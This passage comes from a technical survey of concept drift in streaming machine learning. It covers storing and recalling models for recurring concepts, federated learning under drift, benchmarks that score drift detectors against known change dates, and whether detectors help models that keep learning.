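Later methods use the movement of clusters as a sign of drift. REDLLA clusters the examples at the leaves of a decision tree and measures how far the current clusters have moved from earlier ones. UClust uses CluStream's clusters to detect drifts and recognise returning concepts without labels.

Like other label-free detectors, these methods can't detect differences in labels when the inputs are the same. All ten readers receive the same articles, so clustering the articles can't separate the two groups of readers. A new cluster also doesn't always need a new model. The email user's new business may create a large group of invoices, but a separate model for them would start with little data and have nothing new to learn.

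### Recalling what worked before

A system that stores a model for each concept has to recognise when a concept returns. Gunasekara and colleagues describe several ways to do this. RCD stores a sample of data with each classifier and uses a statistical test to check whether new data come from the same distribution. CPF compares how classifiers behave on recent examples. It works well on artificial streams with clear recurrences, but it hasn't outperformed RCD on real ones. Its successor, ECPF, trains a new classifier and a copy of an old one after each drift and keeps whichever is more accurate, which limits the damage from reusing the wrong classifier. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) describes a system that learns a "fingerprint" of each concept and compares it with later parts of the stream.

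A system can predict well by relearning a concept quickly instead of recognizing it, so one measure of recognition compares when a model was active with when a concept held. Suppose it rains for 1,000 time steps, and one model is active for 800 of them and for 200 dry ones. The model is active for 80% of the rainy steps, and 80% of its active steps are rainy, so its F1 score, which combines the two figures, is 0.8.

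Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, store labelled examples instead of trained models. Their method, MICE, uses TabPFN, a network already trained to make predictions from small tables of data. Its weights stay frozen, and it predicts each new example from up to 1,000 labelled rows supplied as context. Changing the rows changes the rule without any training. Labels arrive in batches of 100, one batch late, and MICE builds its memory as follows:

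1. It cuts the stream into segments of 300 to 700 rows, ending a segment early if the error rate rises significantly.
2. For each stored context, it computes the "recall regret", which is the error rate on the new segment when predicting from the stored rows, minus the error rate when predicting from the segment's own rows. For the second figure it splits the segment in two, so that no row helps to predict itself.
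3. If the lowest regret is at most 0.02, the segment joins that context. Otherwise it becomes a new one.
4. Each context keeps its latest 1,000 rows. MICE stores at most 12 contexts and drops the least recently used.

To predict, MICE weights the stored contexts and three windows of recent rows by exp(−10ℓ), where ℓ is each one's average log loss on the latest labelled batch. If a stored context has a loss of 0.2 and the only alternative has a loss of 0.9, the stored context gets 99.9% of the weight. When a concept returns, its stored context can therefore dominate the prediction after one labelled batch. On real streams, however, the median gap between the two lowest losses was about 0.01, which would split the weight between those two 52% to 48%. Such small gaps may be noise, so a second stage mixes the result with the prediction from the latest 1,000 rows, based on how well each has performed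 over roughly the last ten batches.

Wu and colleagues also derive when recall is worth having. If a concept returns for J batches, the average gain over relearning is approximately

(1/J) × the sum, over batches 2 to J, of (accuracy with the stored rows − accuracy relearned so far)

where negative differences count as zero. Suppose the stored rows give 90% accuracy, and a learner that starts again reaches 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in batches two to five. The gain is (30 + 20 + 10 + 0)/5 = 12 points. If one batch is enough to relearn the concept, the gain is zero. In the hardest of their artificial settings, the formula predicted 10.4 points and a version of MICE without the second stage gained 8.6. On standard stream generators, whose concepts take only about 200 rows to learn, MICE gained 0.1 points.

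| Method | Artificial streams with hard recurring concepts | Real streams |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 67.7% | 73.4% |
| TabPFN, latest 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| TabPFN, rows since the last alarm | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| MICE | 86.4% | 83.8% |

On the artificial streams, most of the improvement over the plain window came from discarding old rows, and recall added 2.3 points. On the 29 real streams, MICE beat the plain window on 24 and never fell more than 0.23 points below it. A simpler remedy, a window of 3,000 rows, took less than half the time and beat one version of MICE on 21 of the 29 real streams. That version was still 0.3 points ahead on average because of large gains on a few sharply drifting streams, including Rialto and four INSECTS streams. The plain window already had the advantage over the forest, so that advantage comes mainly from TabPFN.

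Recall also depends on storing each concept separately. When the researchers used fixed segments of 500 rows and moved the true changes 200 rows into them, many stored contexts mixed two rules, and the gain over starting again at each alarm fell from +3.1 points to −3.7. Cutting segments at detected changes largely solved this, with an average gain of 2.9 points on 72 streams with changes at random positions.

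### MAGIC Net

Separate models can duplicate knowledge that several concepts share. MAGIC Net, which *Don't Look Back in Anger* introduces, reuses one set of weights through masks. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. After an alarm, MAGIC Net freezes its weights and trains three candidates in parallel:

- new masks that start from random values;
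- masks that start from those of the previous concept;
- masks together with new units, half as many as in the original hidden layer.

A mask multiplies each frozen weight by a number between 0 and 1. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a mask value of 0.25 acts as 0.2. The stored weight doesn't change, so the old masks still reproduce the old network. After 30 batches of 128 examples, MAGIC Net keeps the candidate that has predicted best.

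The researchers built 50 streams from each of three sources: air pollution in Seoul, electricity use in a French household and weather in Idaho. The labelling rule changed abruptly several times, for instance from whether the temperature had risen to whether it had not. They compared MAGIC Net with a plain recurrent network and with cPNN, which adds a new network at every alarm. These are average kappas when every alarm was correct:

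| Method | Air: next step | Air: retention | Electricity: next step | Electricity: retention | Weather: next step | Weather: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| cPNN | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| MAGIC Net | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

In the retention test, MAGIC Net could use labels to identify the old concept. It ran all its saved masks on each old test set and, after 500 examples, kept the most accurate. The plain network had only its current weights. The retention scores therefore show that MAGIC Net can recover old rules once it has labels to identify which one applies. During the stream, MAGIC Net tries only the previous concept's masks, so its next-step gains come from reusing weights rather than from restoring the right old masks.

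MAGIC Net added units after only half of the true drifts, whereas cPNN grew at every simulated alarm. On the air data, MAGIC Net grew no more often when 30% of the alarms were false (3.4 times per stream) than when none were (3.6). When the simulated detector instead missed 30% of the drifts, MAGIC Net's retention score on the same data fell from 0.41 to 0.36.

### A fast learner and a slow one

*Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* instead proposes pairing a fast learner with a slow one. The design borrows from the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns new information quickly and the neocortex consolidates it slowly. The fast learner would be a simple statistical model, which needs fewer examples than a deep network, and the slow learner would be a deep network trained with continual learning methods.

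The slow network would supply features to the fast model and, once a concept clearly matters, absorb what the fast model has learned about it. In cybersecurity, for example, the slow network could learn to represent the accounts and machines in a login network, while the fast model flags suspicious routes through them. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unclear whether this exchange would outperform one well-tuned model. MICE similarly separates TabPFN's general knowledge from the rows it uses for the current concept, but it does not update TabPFN's weights from the stream.

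### Grouping clients in federated learning

In federated learning, different rules can hold at once on different devices. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, therefore train several shared models. Their method, FedDrift, stores these models on the server. Each client, meaning a device or organisation that takes part, keeps its own past data and a record of which model each part belongs to. At each time step:

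1. Each client measures every model's loss on its new data and chooses the model with the lowest.
2. If that lowest loss is more than δ above the lowest at the previous step, the client starts a model of its own, which joins the shared list at the next step.
3. The server computes the distance between every two models i and j as max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0), where L_ij is the loss of model i on data that belong to model j. While the smallest distance is below δ, it merges the two closest models by averaging their weights.
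4. The clients of each model train it together.

Suppose all ten readers begin with the same tastes, δ is 0.1, and then five readers reverse. The shared program's error rate for those five jumps from 10% to 90%, so each of them starts a new program. At the next step, each new program gets 20% of its own reader's articles wrong and 25% of the other four readers' articles. The distance between any two new programs is 0.05, so they merge. The original program gets 10% of its own articles wrong and 90% of the reversed readers' articles, a distance of at least 0.8, so it stays separate. If a sixth reader reverses later, the merged program already has a low loss for that reader, so the reader joins it instead of starting a new one.

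Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested each model on the next time step's data, leaving out steps where a drift had just occurred:

| Method | SINE-2 | MNIST-4 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all data | 52.1% | 83.0% | 58.6% |
| One model trained on the latest data | 86.3% | 81.4% | 58.9% |
| FedDrift | 97.4% | 93.8% | 64.8% |
| Separate models with the true groups given | 98.5% | 94.3% | not tested |

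In tests on SINE-2, an artificial dataset with two concepts, and MNIST-4, a handwritten-digit dataset with four, clients moved between concepts at different times. FedDrift's results came close to those of a version that was given the true groups. On SEA-2, another artificial dataset, a single model trained on the latest data scored 87.9% and FedDrift scored 87.3%, so separate models brought no benefit there.

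The satellite images show types of building and land use, and each world region was one client. Single-unit homes became much more common in the African images in 2014. FedDrift responded by moving Africa to a model it had already created for Oceania, and in 2016 it gave Africa a separate model.

### Wrong groups

Two clients' losses can differ because their labels follow different rules or because they have different mixes of classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 20 clients uneven shares of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then swapped some labels for some clients (*Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*). FedDrift scored 48.2%, compared with 61.0% for one shared model, although both scored 78.6% without drift. In similar tests on Fashion-MNIST, FedDrift created new models at the drift but failed to merge the models that shared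 a rule. It merged them correctly when the classes were spread evenly across clients.

Separate models can also hurt performance when all clients share a rule. On the same 20 clients without drift, IFCA, a method that groups clients by loss, scored 64.1%. The researchers attribute this to several models learning from similar data, each with fewer examples.

FedCCFA shares every layer except the last and groups clients separately for each class. To reduce the effect of uneven classes, each client first trains a last layer from the same initial weights on five examples of every class. The server then compares the trained weights to form the groups. In the paper that introduced it, FedCCFA scored 77.0% in the test where FedDrift scored 48.2%. On a harder dataset with even more uneven classes, poor image features led to wrong groups, so FedCCFA scored 40.9%, compared with 42.2% for one shared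 model.

Even with the right groups, a system can discard useful data. In *FedDAA*, Peng and Tang (2025) combined changed labels (real drift) with rotated images (virtual drift). For each client, their method averages the model's outputs over the examples of each class, and the server clusters the results. If a client's old and new data fall in different clusters, the client trains only on the new data; otherwise it uses both. On CIFAR-10, FedDAA averaged 66.0%, compared with 58.2% for FedDrift and 35.2% for one shared model.

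The improvement came partly from retaining what was learned from earlier rotations. At the end, both methods scored about 70% on the latest rotation, but on unrotated images, last seen two steps earlier, FedDrift scored 28% to 37% and FedDAA 60% to 66%. A large enough change in the images could also shift the model's average outputs, so the test could wrongly flag it as real drift.

### Growing memory

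The system has to test every stored model before it can choose one. FedDrift sends all its models to all clients, so communication grows with the number of models times the number of clients. Limiting FedDrift to one new shared model per step lowered accuracy on MNIST-4 by only 0.9 points. Sharing models also raises a privacy problem, because a model trained by a single client goes to all the others.

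Merging segments reduces computation. With fixed segments, MICE ran an average of 8.4 contexts and windows per batch, compared with 14.2 for a version that stored every segment separately, and was slightly more accurate on artificial streams. It still took 1.07 seconds per batch, about five times as long as one window of 1,000 rows. The limit of 12 contexts caps the running time, but dropping the least recently used context can delete the concept that would be slowest to relearn.

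## How well detectors find changes whose dates are known

Systems that store a model for each concept need reliable drift detection. MAGIC Net's retention score fell when a simulated detector missed 30% of the drifts, and real detectors can miss more. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues tested 14 detectors on changes whose dates were known. SEED, which ranked best overall, missed about 42% of the abrupt changes in which one class took another's label.

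Grading a detector requires knowing when the data changed, and recordings of real streams rarely include that information. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (2020), Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues point out that a method that could tell whether any stream contains drift would be a perfect drift detector, so they looked for indirect evidence instead. On the Electricity dataset, a tree that stopped learning after the first 10% of the data was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one that kept learning. The data evidently changed, but the gap doesn't show when. Gower-Winter and colleagues also list the inability to verify all drift as a known limit of detection.

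Artificial streams give the exact date of each change, but the rules that assign their labels are very simple. In SEA, a common example, the label depends only on whether the sum of two of the three features passes a threshold. A detector that does well on such streams may do badly on data with dozens of noisy features.

### Putting a known change into real data

Cerqueira and colleagues combined the two approaches by making artificial changes to seven real datasets, including Electricity, Forest Covertype, Rialto and the NOAA weather records. Each trial went as follows:

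1. They shuffled the dataset, which spreads any existing drift evenly over the stream.
2. They picked a random starting point for the drift, between 50% and 80% of the way through.
3. From that point on, they changed every example (abrupt drift) or changed examples with a probability that rose steadily from 0 to 1 (gradual drift).
4. A Hoeffding tree predicted each example and then trained on it, while most of the detectors monitored its errors.

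They used four kinds of change:

- **Label swap:** every example of one class gets the label of another.
- **Feature permutation:** the features switch places, as if someone had mixed up the columns of a table.
- **Class prior:** some examples of one class disappear, so that class becomes rarer.
- **Feature filtering:** examples disappear if one feature is above its earlier median.

A label swap is real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Feature filtering is virtual drift, because the remaining examples keep their labels. The researchers ran 50 trials for each dataset and kind of drift.

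Choosing a detector's settings on the test data would inflate its results. For each dataset, the researchers therefore tried 30 random configurations of every detector on the other six datasets and kept each detector's best configuration.

### Scoring a list of alarms

Let d_s and d_e be the examples at which a drift starts and ends. An alarm at time a is correct if

d_s − δ_pre ≤ a ≤ d_e + δ_max

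The allowance δ_pre is for early alarms, as when an event disturbs the data shortly before the recorded drift. It was zero in these tests because nothing announces an artificial change. The deadline δ_max ranged from 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. The main scores are:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms
recall = correct alarms / (correct alarms + missed drifts)
episode recall = detected drifts / all drifts
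F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
normalised detection time = average delay since d_s / δ_max

Suppose the mail reaching a spam filter changes abruptly at messages 6,000, 12,000 and 17,000, and δ_max is 1,000 messages. A detector raises alarms at 2,500, 6,200, 6,700, 9,000 and 12,600. Three of the five alarms are correct, so precision is 60%. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because both alarms for the first drift count, and F1 is 0.67. Episode recall counts that drift only once, so it is 2/3, or 67%. The first alarms came 200 and 600 messages after their drifts, so the normalised detection time is 0.4. The missed drift doesn't affect this figure, so it should be reported with episode recall.

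These scores depend heavily on the deadline. If δ_max were 500, only the alarm at 6,200 would be correct. For the same alarms, precision would drop to 20%, recall to 33% and F1 to 0.25.

Haug and colleagues warn that each measure is easy to maximise by itself. A detector that raises an alarm at every step misses no drift, and one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall, but it should still be compared with a baseline. A timer that raises an alarm every δ_max examples, without reading any data, would always detect the drift. Given the lengths of the seven datasets, about one in 18 of its alarms would be correct, and its average F1 for abrupt drift would be roughly 0.1.

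### Which detectors did best

SEED compares short-term with long-term error statistics. STEPD tests whether accuracy in a short recent window differs from accuracy before it. For example, if a filter made 200 errors in 1,000 messages and then 15 in the next 30, the two error rates differ by about four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. ABCD looks for changes in the errors, and ABCD(X) applies the same method to the input features without using labels. GMA monitors a moving average of the errors, with more weight on recent ones.

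These are average F1 scores for abrupt drift:

| Detector | Label swap | Feature permutation | Class prior | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ABCD | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
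| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

SEED and STEPD ranked near the top in most settings, but their scores were still modest. On label swaps, DDM and Page–Hinkley did no better than the timer would. GMA found 97% to 100% of drifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. A system that retrained at each alarm would retrain unnecessarily at least 11 times for each correct alarm.

ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the features abruptly changed places, and close to last when labels were swapped. It also scored zero or close to it when examples of one class, or examples with high values of one feature, were removed. The researchers say it failed because it can't detect changes in the labels. That explains the label swaps, which leave the inputs unchanged. It doesn't explain the removals, which generally change the distribution of the inputs, so a detector that monitors the inputs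 can still miss a change in them.

Gradual drift was harder to detect than abrupt drift. ADWIN's recall on feature permutation fell from 55% to 10%, and ABCD(X)'s from 96% to 76%, even though the window for a correct alarm included the whole transition and so gave the detectors more time. DDM was an exception. Its recall on label swaps rose from 21% to 78%, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. Tuning for F1 had probably selected very sensitive settings. But on three artificial generators, nearly all detectors scored higher on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, and the longer window may be part of the reason.

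Tuning raised most detectors' median F1. Much of STEPD's success came from tuning, but SEED did about as well with its default settings, so SEED is the easier choice for an operator who has no drifts with known dates to tune on.

### The model affects the ranking

The main tests used only one kind of model. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped labels in Electricity and tried five. These are the F1 scores with three of them, including OzaBoost, an ensemble that uses boosting:

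| Detector | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive random forest | OzaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| STEPD | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| HDDMW | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| ADWIN | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely stable across models and that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations. This is hard to reconcile with the last row, where Page–Hinkley equalled STEPD when it monitored OzaBoost. Its result of zero with the forest is consistent with Minato and colleagues' finding that a forest can recover before enough errors add up to trigger the alarm.

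Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found that the choice of classifier had an even larger effect on a detector's performance. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, but 1,408 when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. On a score that combines false alarms, delay and missed drifts, DDM was the best of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree.

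They therefore replaced the usual learner with a deliberately simple one. It divides the input space into a grid, counts the labels in each cell over the last W examples, and predicts the most common label in the cell. After an abrupt change, all the old examples have left its memory within W steps, so W also serves as the deadline for a correct alarm. Further alarms for a drift that the detector has already found count neither for nor against it. The combined score is

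M_1 = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − normalised delay)

For the spam example, this gives 2/3 × (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.2. The share of false alarms is 2/4 because the repeated alarm at 6,700 is not counted.

One benchmark tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 streams, including real INSECTS recordings with known drift dates. ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts, while SEED was fast but raised more false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM reacted slowly but raised few false alarms, and their combined scores were competitive. No detector was best on every measure. Page–Hinkley did better here than in the other benchmark, which used a different learner, settings and scoring, any of which could explain the difference.

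### What shuffling leaves out

Shuffling lets Cerqueira and colleagues start with data free of existing drift, but it also removes runs of labels, seasons and other patterns in time. Suppose spam arrives in bursts, and a filter misses 40% of spam but misclassifies only 10% of legitimate mail. Its errors then arrive in bursts too, even without drift. Common detectors assume independent errors, so a burst can look like a change. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) proved in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* that autocorrelated labels generally violate this assumption, but they found the practical effect small, especially when a test used at least 50 observations.

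The benchmark also supplies every label immediately and includes only one drift per trial. With delayed labels, any detector that monitors errors would raise its alarms later, and some would come after the deadline.

False alarms can be a problem even for detectors that read only inputs. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five detectors under continuous monitoring, and several often raised alarms when there was no drift. The population stability index, which compares how two batches are distributed across a set of bins, raised alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 examples. Correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive to real changes.

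### Accuracy as a stand-in for detection

When nobody knows the dates, researchers often replace the classifier at every alarm and treat higher accuracy as proof of better detection. Bifet warned against this in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), because restarts unrelated to drift can raise accuracy when consecutive examples tend to share a label, as Žliobaitė had found on the Electricity dataset. According to Almeida and colleagues, a trigger that Bifet set to fire at regular intervals beat some leading detectors on Electricity and Forest Covertype.

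Žliobaitė and colleagues separated the effect of label order from that of drift by restarting a naive Bayes classifier at random moments on three versions of the same two datasets. The first version was the original. The second kept the order of the labels but shuffled the examples within each class, which removed the drift and preserved the runs of identical labels. In both versions, accuracy rose with the number of restarts, although every restart in the second was a false alarm. The third version was fully shuffled, and more restarts lowered accuracy because each one left the model with less data.

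Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of drift detection even when labels don't come in runs. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) used a "detector" that raised alarms at random on artificial streams. The main experiment used 500 streams, each with 100,000 examples and 3 to 25 abrupt drifts. A classifier trained on the first 200 examples stayed fixed until an alarm triggered its replacement. Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed drifts, the strongest relationship among eight measures of detection, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from the nearest drift. This pattern held for all five classifiers tested.

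False alarms do unusually little harm in this design. If each replacement also trains on a single batch of 200 examples, a false alarm swaps one small model for another and discards little. Replacing a Hoeffding tree that has grown over 50,000 examples would discard much more. Aguiar and Cano, in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), report that false alarms can mislead the classifier and reduce accuracy, particularly when a drift affects only part of the data. They also found that some detectors raise an alarm when the error rate improves, for instance after a tree adds a useful branch. A false alarm can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the stream and the model.

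Results also depend on the choice of artificial stream. Komorniczak compared seven generators and found almost no relationship between accuracy and detection quality on Sine and Agrawal, where drift barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. When the drift was gradual or incremental, later detection tended to go with higher accuracy. A model built late in the transition has more examples of the new concept to learn from, so the best time to retrain may be well after a detector could first find the change.

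Researchers still judge detectors indirectly, by the classifier's performance, even when they know the dates of the changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, from June 2026, tested detectors on artificial streams with abrupt changes at examples 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. It compared them by the classifier's AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance. With naive Bayes, the average AUC was 0.55 for all six window-based detectors, so readers can't tell from these scores which detectors found the three changes.

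## Whether a detector helps a model that already adapts

A drift detector can improve predictions by triggering a reset or replacement at the right moment, and it can tell people that something has changed. Both are harder when the model learns from every example, because it starts to correct itself before any alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues object more fundamentally that drift detection is ill-posed, mainly because nobody can check in practice whether an alarm on a real stream was right.

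### How the window affects the drift a detector finds

Most detectors compare the older part of a window with the newer part. The "window dilemma" is that the result depends on where the window begins and where the detector cuts it, and nobody can choose the right places without already knowing how the data changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of normally distributed numbers. The standard deviation is always 1, but the mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, so the first and last concepts differ by 10. If the rise is steady, the two parts of the window have these averages:

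| Cut after step | Older part | Newer part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

If the cut is early, the average before it is close to the starting concept, but the average after it is far from the final one. A late cut has the opposite effect. If the cut is in the middle, which is common in practice, neither average matches its concept. Wherever the cut falls, the two averages differ by 5, half the true change.

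The width of the window matters even more. In a window of 10 steps, the two halves differ by 0.5. With one number per step, the standard error of that difference is 0.63, so a test would usually miss the change. In the full window, the halves differ by 5 and the standard error is 0.2. The same stream can therefore seem stable or drifting, depending on the window's width. A window can also make a stable pattern look like drift. A detector that compares this morning's electricity demand with last night's will find a change every day, while one that compares whole days may find none.

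Every cut of the full window reveals a large difference, so the choice of cut changes the measured size of the drift but not whether there is any. The example therefore doesn't show that drift is only a product of windowing. A detector can also ignore the middle of the window and compare the first ten steps with the last ten, which gives averages of 0.5 and 9.5, close to the truth.

With abrupt drift, a badly placed cut can hide most of the change. Suppose a spam filter's error rate jumps from 20% to 50% for the last 100 messages of a 1,000-message window. Cutting the window in the middle gives error rates of 20% and 26%. ADWIN largely avoids this problem by trying many cuts, one of which should fall close to the change.

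### Forests and single trees on 11 streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared 22 methods by prequential accuracy on 11 real or partly real streams. They gave single Hoeffding trees and naive Bayes classifiers one of four detectors, two that monitor errors (DDM and ADWIN) and two that monitor inputs (D3 and IBDD). At each alarm, the model started again from nothing. They also tested four forests that keep learning:

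- the adaptive random forest, which has a detector in every tree;
- the aggregated Mondrian forest, which learns from each example and has no detectors;
- an ordinary batch random forest, retrained at intervals on all the data so far;
- the same batch forest, retrained only on the examples since the last retraining.

The batch forests were at a disadvantage because they learned only once every 50 examples on eight of the streams, every 500 on two and every 5,000 on one. The researchers therefore reran the two online forests on the same schedules. The accuracies below are plain averages over the 11 streams.

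| Method | Median rank | Accuracy | Accuracy on the batch schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 2 | 79.9% | 74.5% |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | 3 | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Batch forest, all data so far | 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Batch forest, latest data | 4 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Single Hoeffding trees with detectors | 9 to 12 | 67.7% to 71.5% | not tested |
| Single Hoeffding tree, no detector | 13 | 66.7% | not tested |

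The type of model mattered more than the detector. The best detector raised a single tree's average accuracy by about 5 points, while a Mondrian forest with no detector scored nearly 14 points higher than the single tree with no detector.

Detectors did help the single tree, even though its leaves already learn from every example. DDM raised its accuracy on seven streams and lowered it on two, for an average gain of 3.2 points. Part of that gain has little to do with detecting drift. On Electricity and Forest Covertype, where repeating the last label already scores well, resetting the tree every 60 examples did about as well as DDM or better. But on a recording of flying insects with abrupt changes, the same resets were far too frequent and cut the tree's accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0%, whereas DDM avoided such frequent resets and raised it to 60.5%.

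When all four forests followed the same schedule, one of the two batch forests came first on every stream. The one trained on all the data won eight streams, and the one trained on the latest data won the other three, Electricity and two insect recordings. Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping the data and retraining works best.

A detector may still help in choosing between the two batch forests, because the right choice depends on whether old data are still valid, which a detector is meant to help determine. On the abrupt insect stream, the forest trained on all the data scored 6.6 points lower than the one trained on the latest data, but on Yoga, another of the streams, it scored 16.1 points higher.

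Retraining on all past data also takes a lot of computation. Rialto has 82,250 records, so doing so every 50 records means training 1,645 forests on a total of about 68 million rows, more than 800 times the length of the stream.

The eight streams where old data helped may also contain little harmful drift, which would make them a poor test of detectors. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found such a case while screening datasets. In a set of card transactions, 190 of 428 features had shifted between the first half and the second, but a fraud model's performance did not consistently fall.

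Gower-Winter and colleagues used default settings throughout, which they considered fairer than tuning each method to each stream. But in the comparison on equal schedules, those defaults probably gave the adaptive random forest 10 trees and the batch forest 100. The adaptive random forest has 10 trees by default in scikit-multiflow, a predecessor of the River library they used, although it has 100 in CapyMOA, another stream-learning library. Batch forests have 100 by default, according to NeuroData's documentation for a library derived from scikit-learn.

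### What follows if nobody can verify an alarm

When the dates of drift are unknown, researchers often treat better predictions as proof that a detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because although good detection may raise accuracy, a rise doesn't prove that the detector works.

If nobody can verify a detector's alarms on an ordinary real stream, its precision and recall can't be calculated there, and a gain in accuracy isn't evidence that the alarms matched real changes. Both conclusions seem sound, and they are a good reason to distrust a dashboard that reports only "drift detected".

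The question can still have an answer. ADWIN tests whether a model's average loss differs between two stretches of data. Under its assumptions, its guarantee against false cuts holds whether or not anyone checks a particular alarm. People can also confirm some alarms by investigating them. If a filter's operators find a fraud campaign or a faulty software update, they have good evidence that the change was real.

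Detectors may still improve predictions, and accuracy measures this directly, even when no one knows when drift occurred. The study of 11 streams doesn't show whether detectors help forests, because its best-ranked model contains detectors and it didn't test the same forest with them switched off. Similarly, a batch forest's higher accuracy doesn't show that detectors miss changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues write that detection isn't pointless, but that "its current purpose is misplaced". They would prefer methods that show where and how the data changed.

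### A perfect alarm for a learner that adapts

A fairer test compares the same learner with a perfect detector and with no detector. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, did this using 500 streams from each of four artificial generators. Each stream had 1,000 examples, with one abrupt real drift near the middle. A nearest-neighbour classifier, a logistic regression and a Hoeffding tree learned from every example and restarted from scratch at each alarm. The perfect detector, an "oracle", raised its alarm exactly at the drift. They also tested three real detectors, including ADWIN, at six levels of sensitivity.

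The oracle clearly reduced errors on Sine, where the labels flip, and on Agrawal. On RandomRBF, the result depended on the learner. On SEA, a learner with the oracle did about as well as one with no detector, but runs in which a real detector found the change had more errors than runs without a detector. Sensitive settings probably explain part of this, since they find more changes but also raise more false alarms.

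The size of the drift explains much of the difference between Sine and SEA. A drift in SEA moves the threshold for the sum of two features, each between 0 and 10. Minato and colleagues calculate that moving it from a to b changes this share of the labels:

|b² − a²| / 200

Moving the threshold from 8 to 9 changes 8.5% of the labels, so the old rule is still right for 91.5% of examples, but a reset discards the whole rule.

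Suppose a model that is reset makes 40 extra errors while it relearns, and a model that keeps adapting recovers steadily over 200 examples. After a drift that changes 8.5% of the labels, the adapting model makes about 200 × 0.085 / 2 = 8.5 extra errors, so a perfectly timed reset adds more than 30 errors. If every label flips, the adapting model makes about 100 extra errors, and a reset avoids 60 of them. With these figures, a reset reduces errors only if the drift changes more than 40% of the labels.

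Real detectors also make mistakes. Vaquet and Hinder examined 36 combinations of generator, learner and detector. In 26 of them, the model tended to make more errors when there were more false alarms, and in two it tended to make fewer. In 23, the error rate rose as the first alarm got further from the drift. Even correct alarms could do harm when there were several, because each one reset a model that had only just begun to learn the new concept.

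A change can also be too short to be worth reacting to. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) considers a concept that changes for a single example and then returns. A perfect detector reports both changes, so the model has to retrain twice, whereas a model that ignores them risks one wrong prediction.

### Retraining on a schedule

Dasari's study compared alarms with periodic retraining, which many companies already use. It tested a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent, on artificial streams of 10,000 examples and on records of network intrusions and loan defaults. It compared four policies: retraining on a schedule, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, retraining when ADWIN raised an alarm, and never retraining. The study allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream, and the old model kept making predictions until the new one was ready.

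When the model also learned from every example, the choice made almost no difference. After the drift, all four versions were right 77.1% to 77.4% of the time on the artificial streams. None of the 54 comparisons across the three datasets met Dasari's criterion for a practical difference, which required a gap of more than two points. ADWIN triggered only about one retraining per stream under abrupt or gradual drift, because the continual updates kept the error rate steady.

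The choice mattered a great deal when the model stayed frozen between retrainings. These are the accuracies after the drift on the artificial streams:

| Retraining | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

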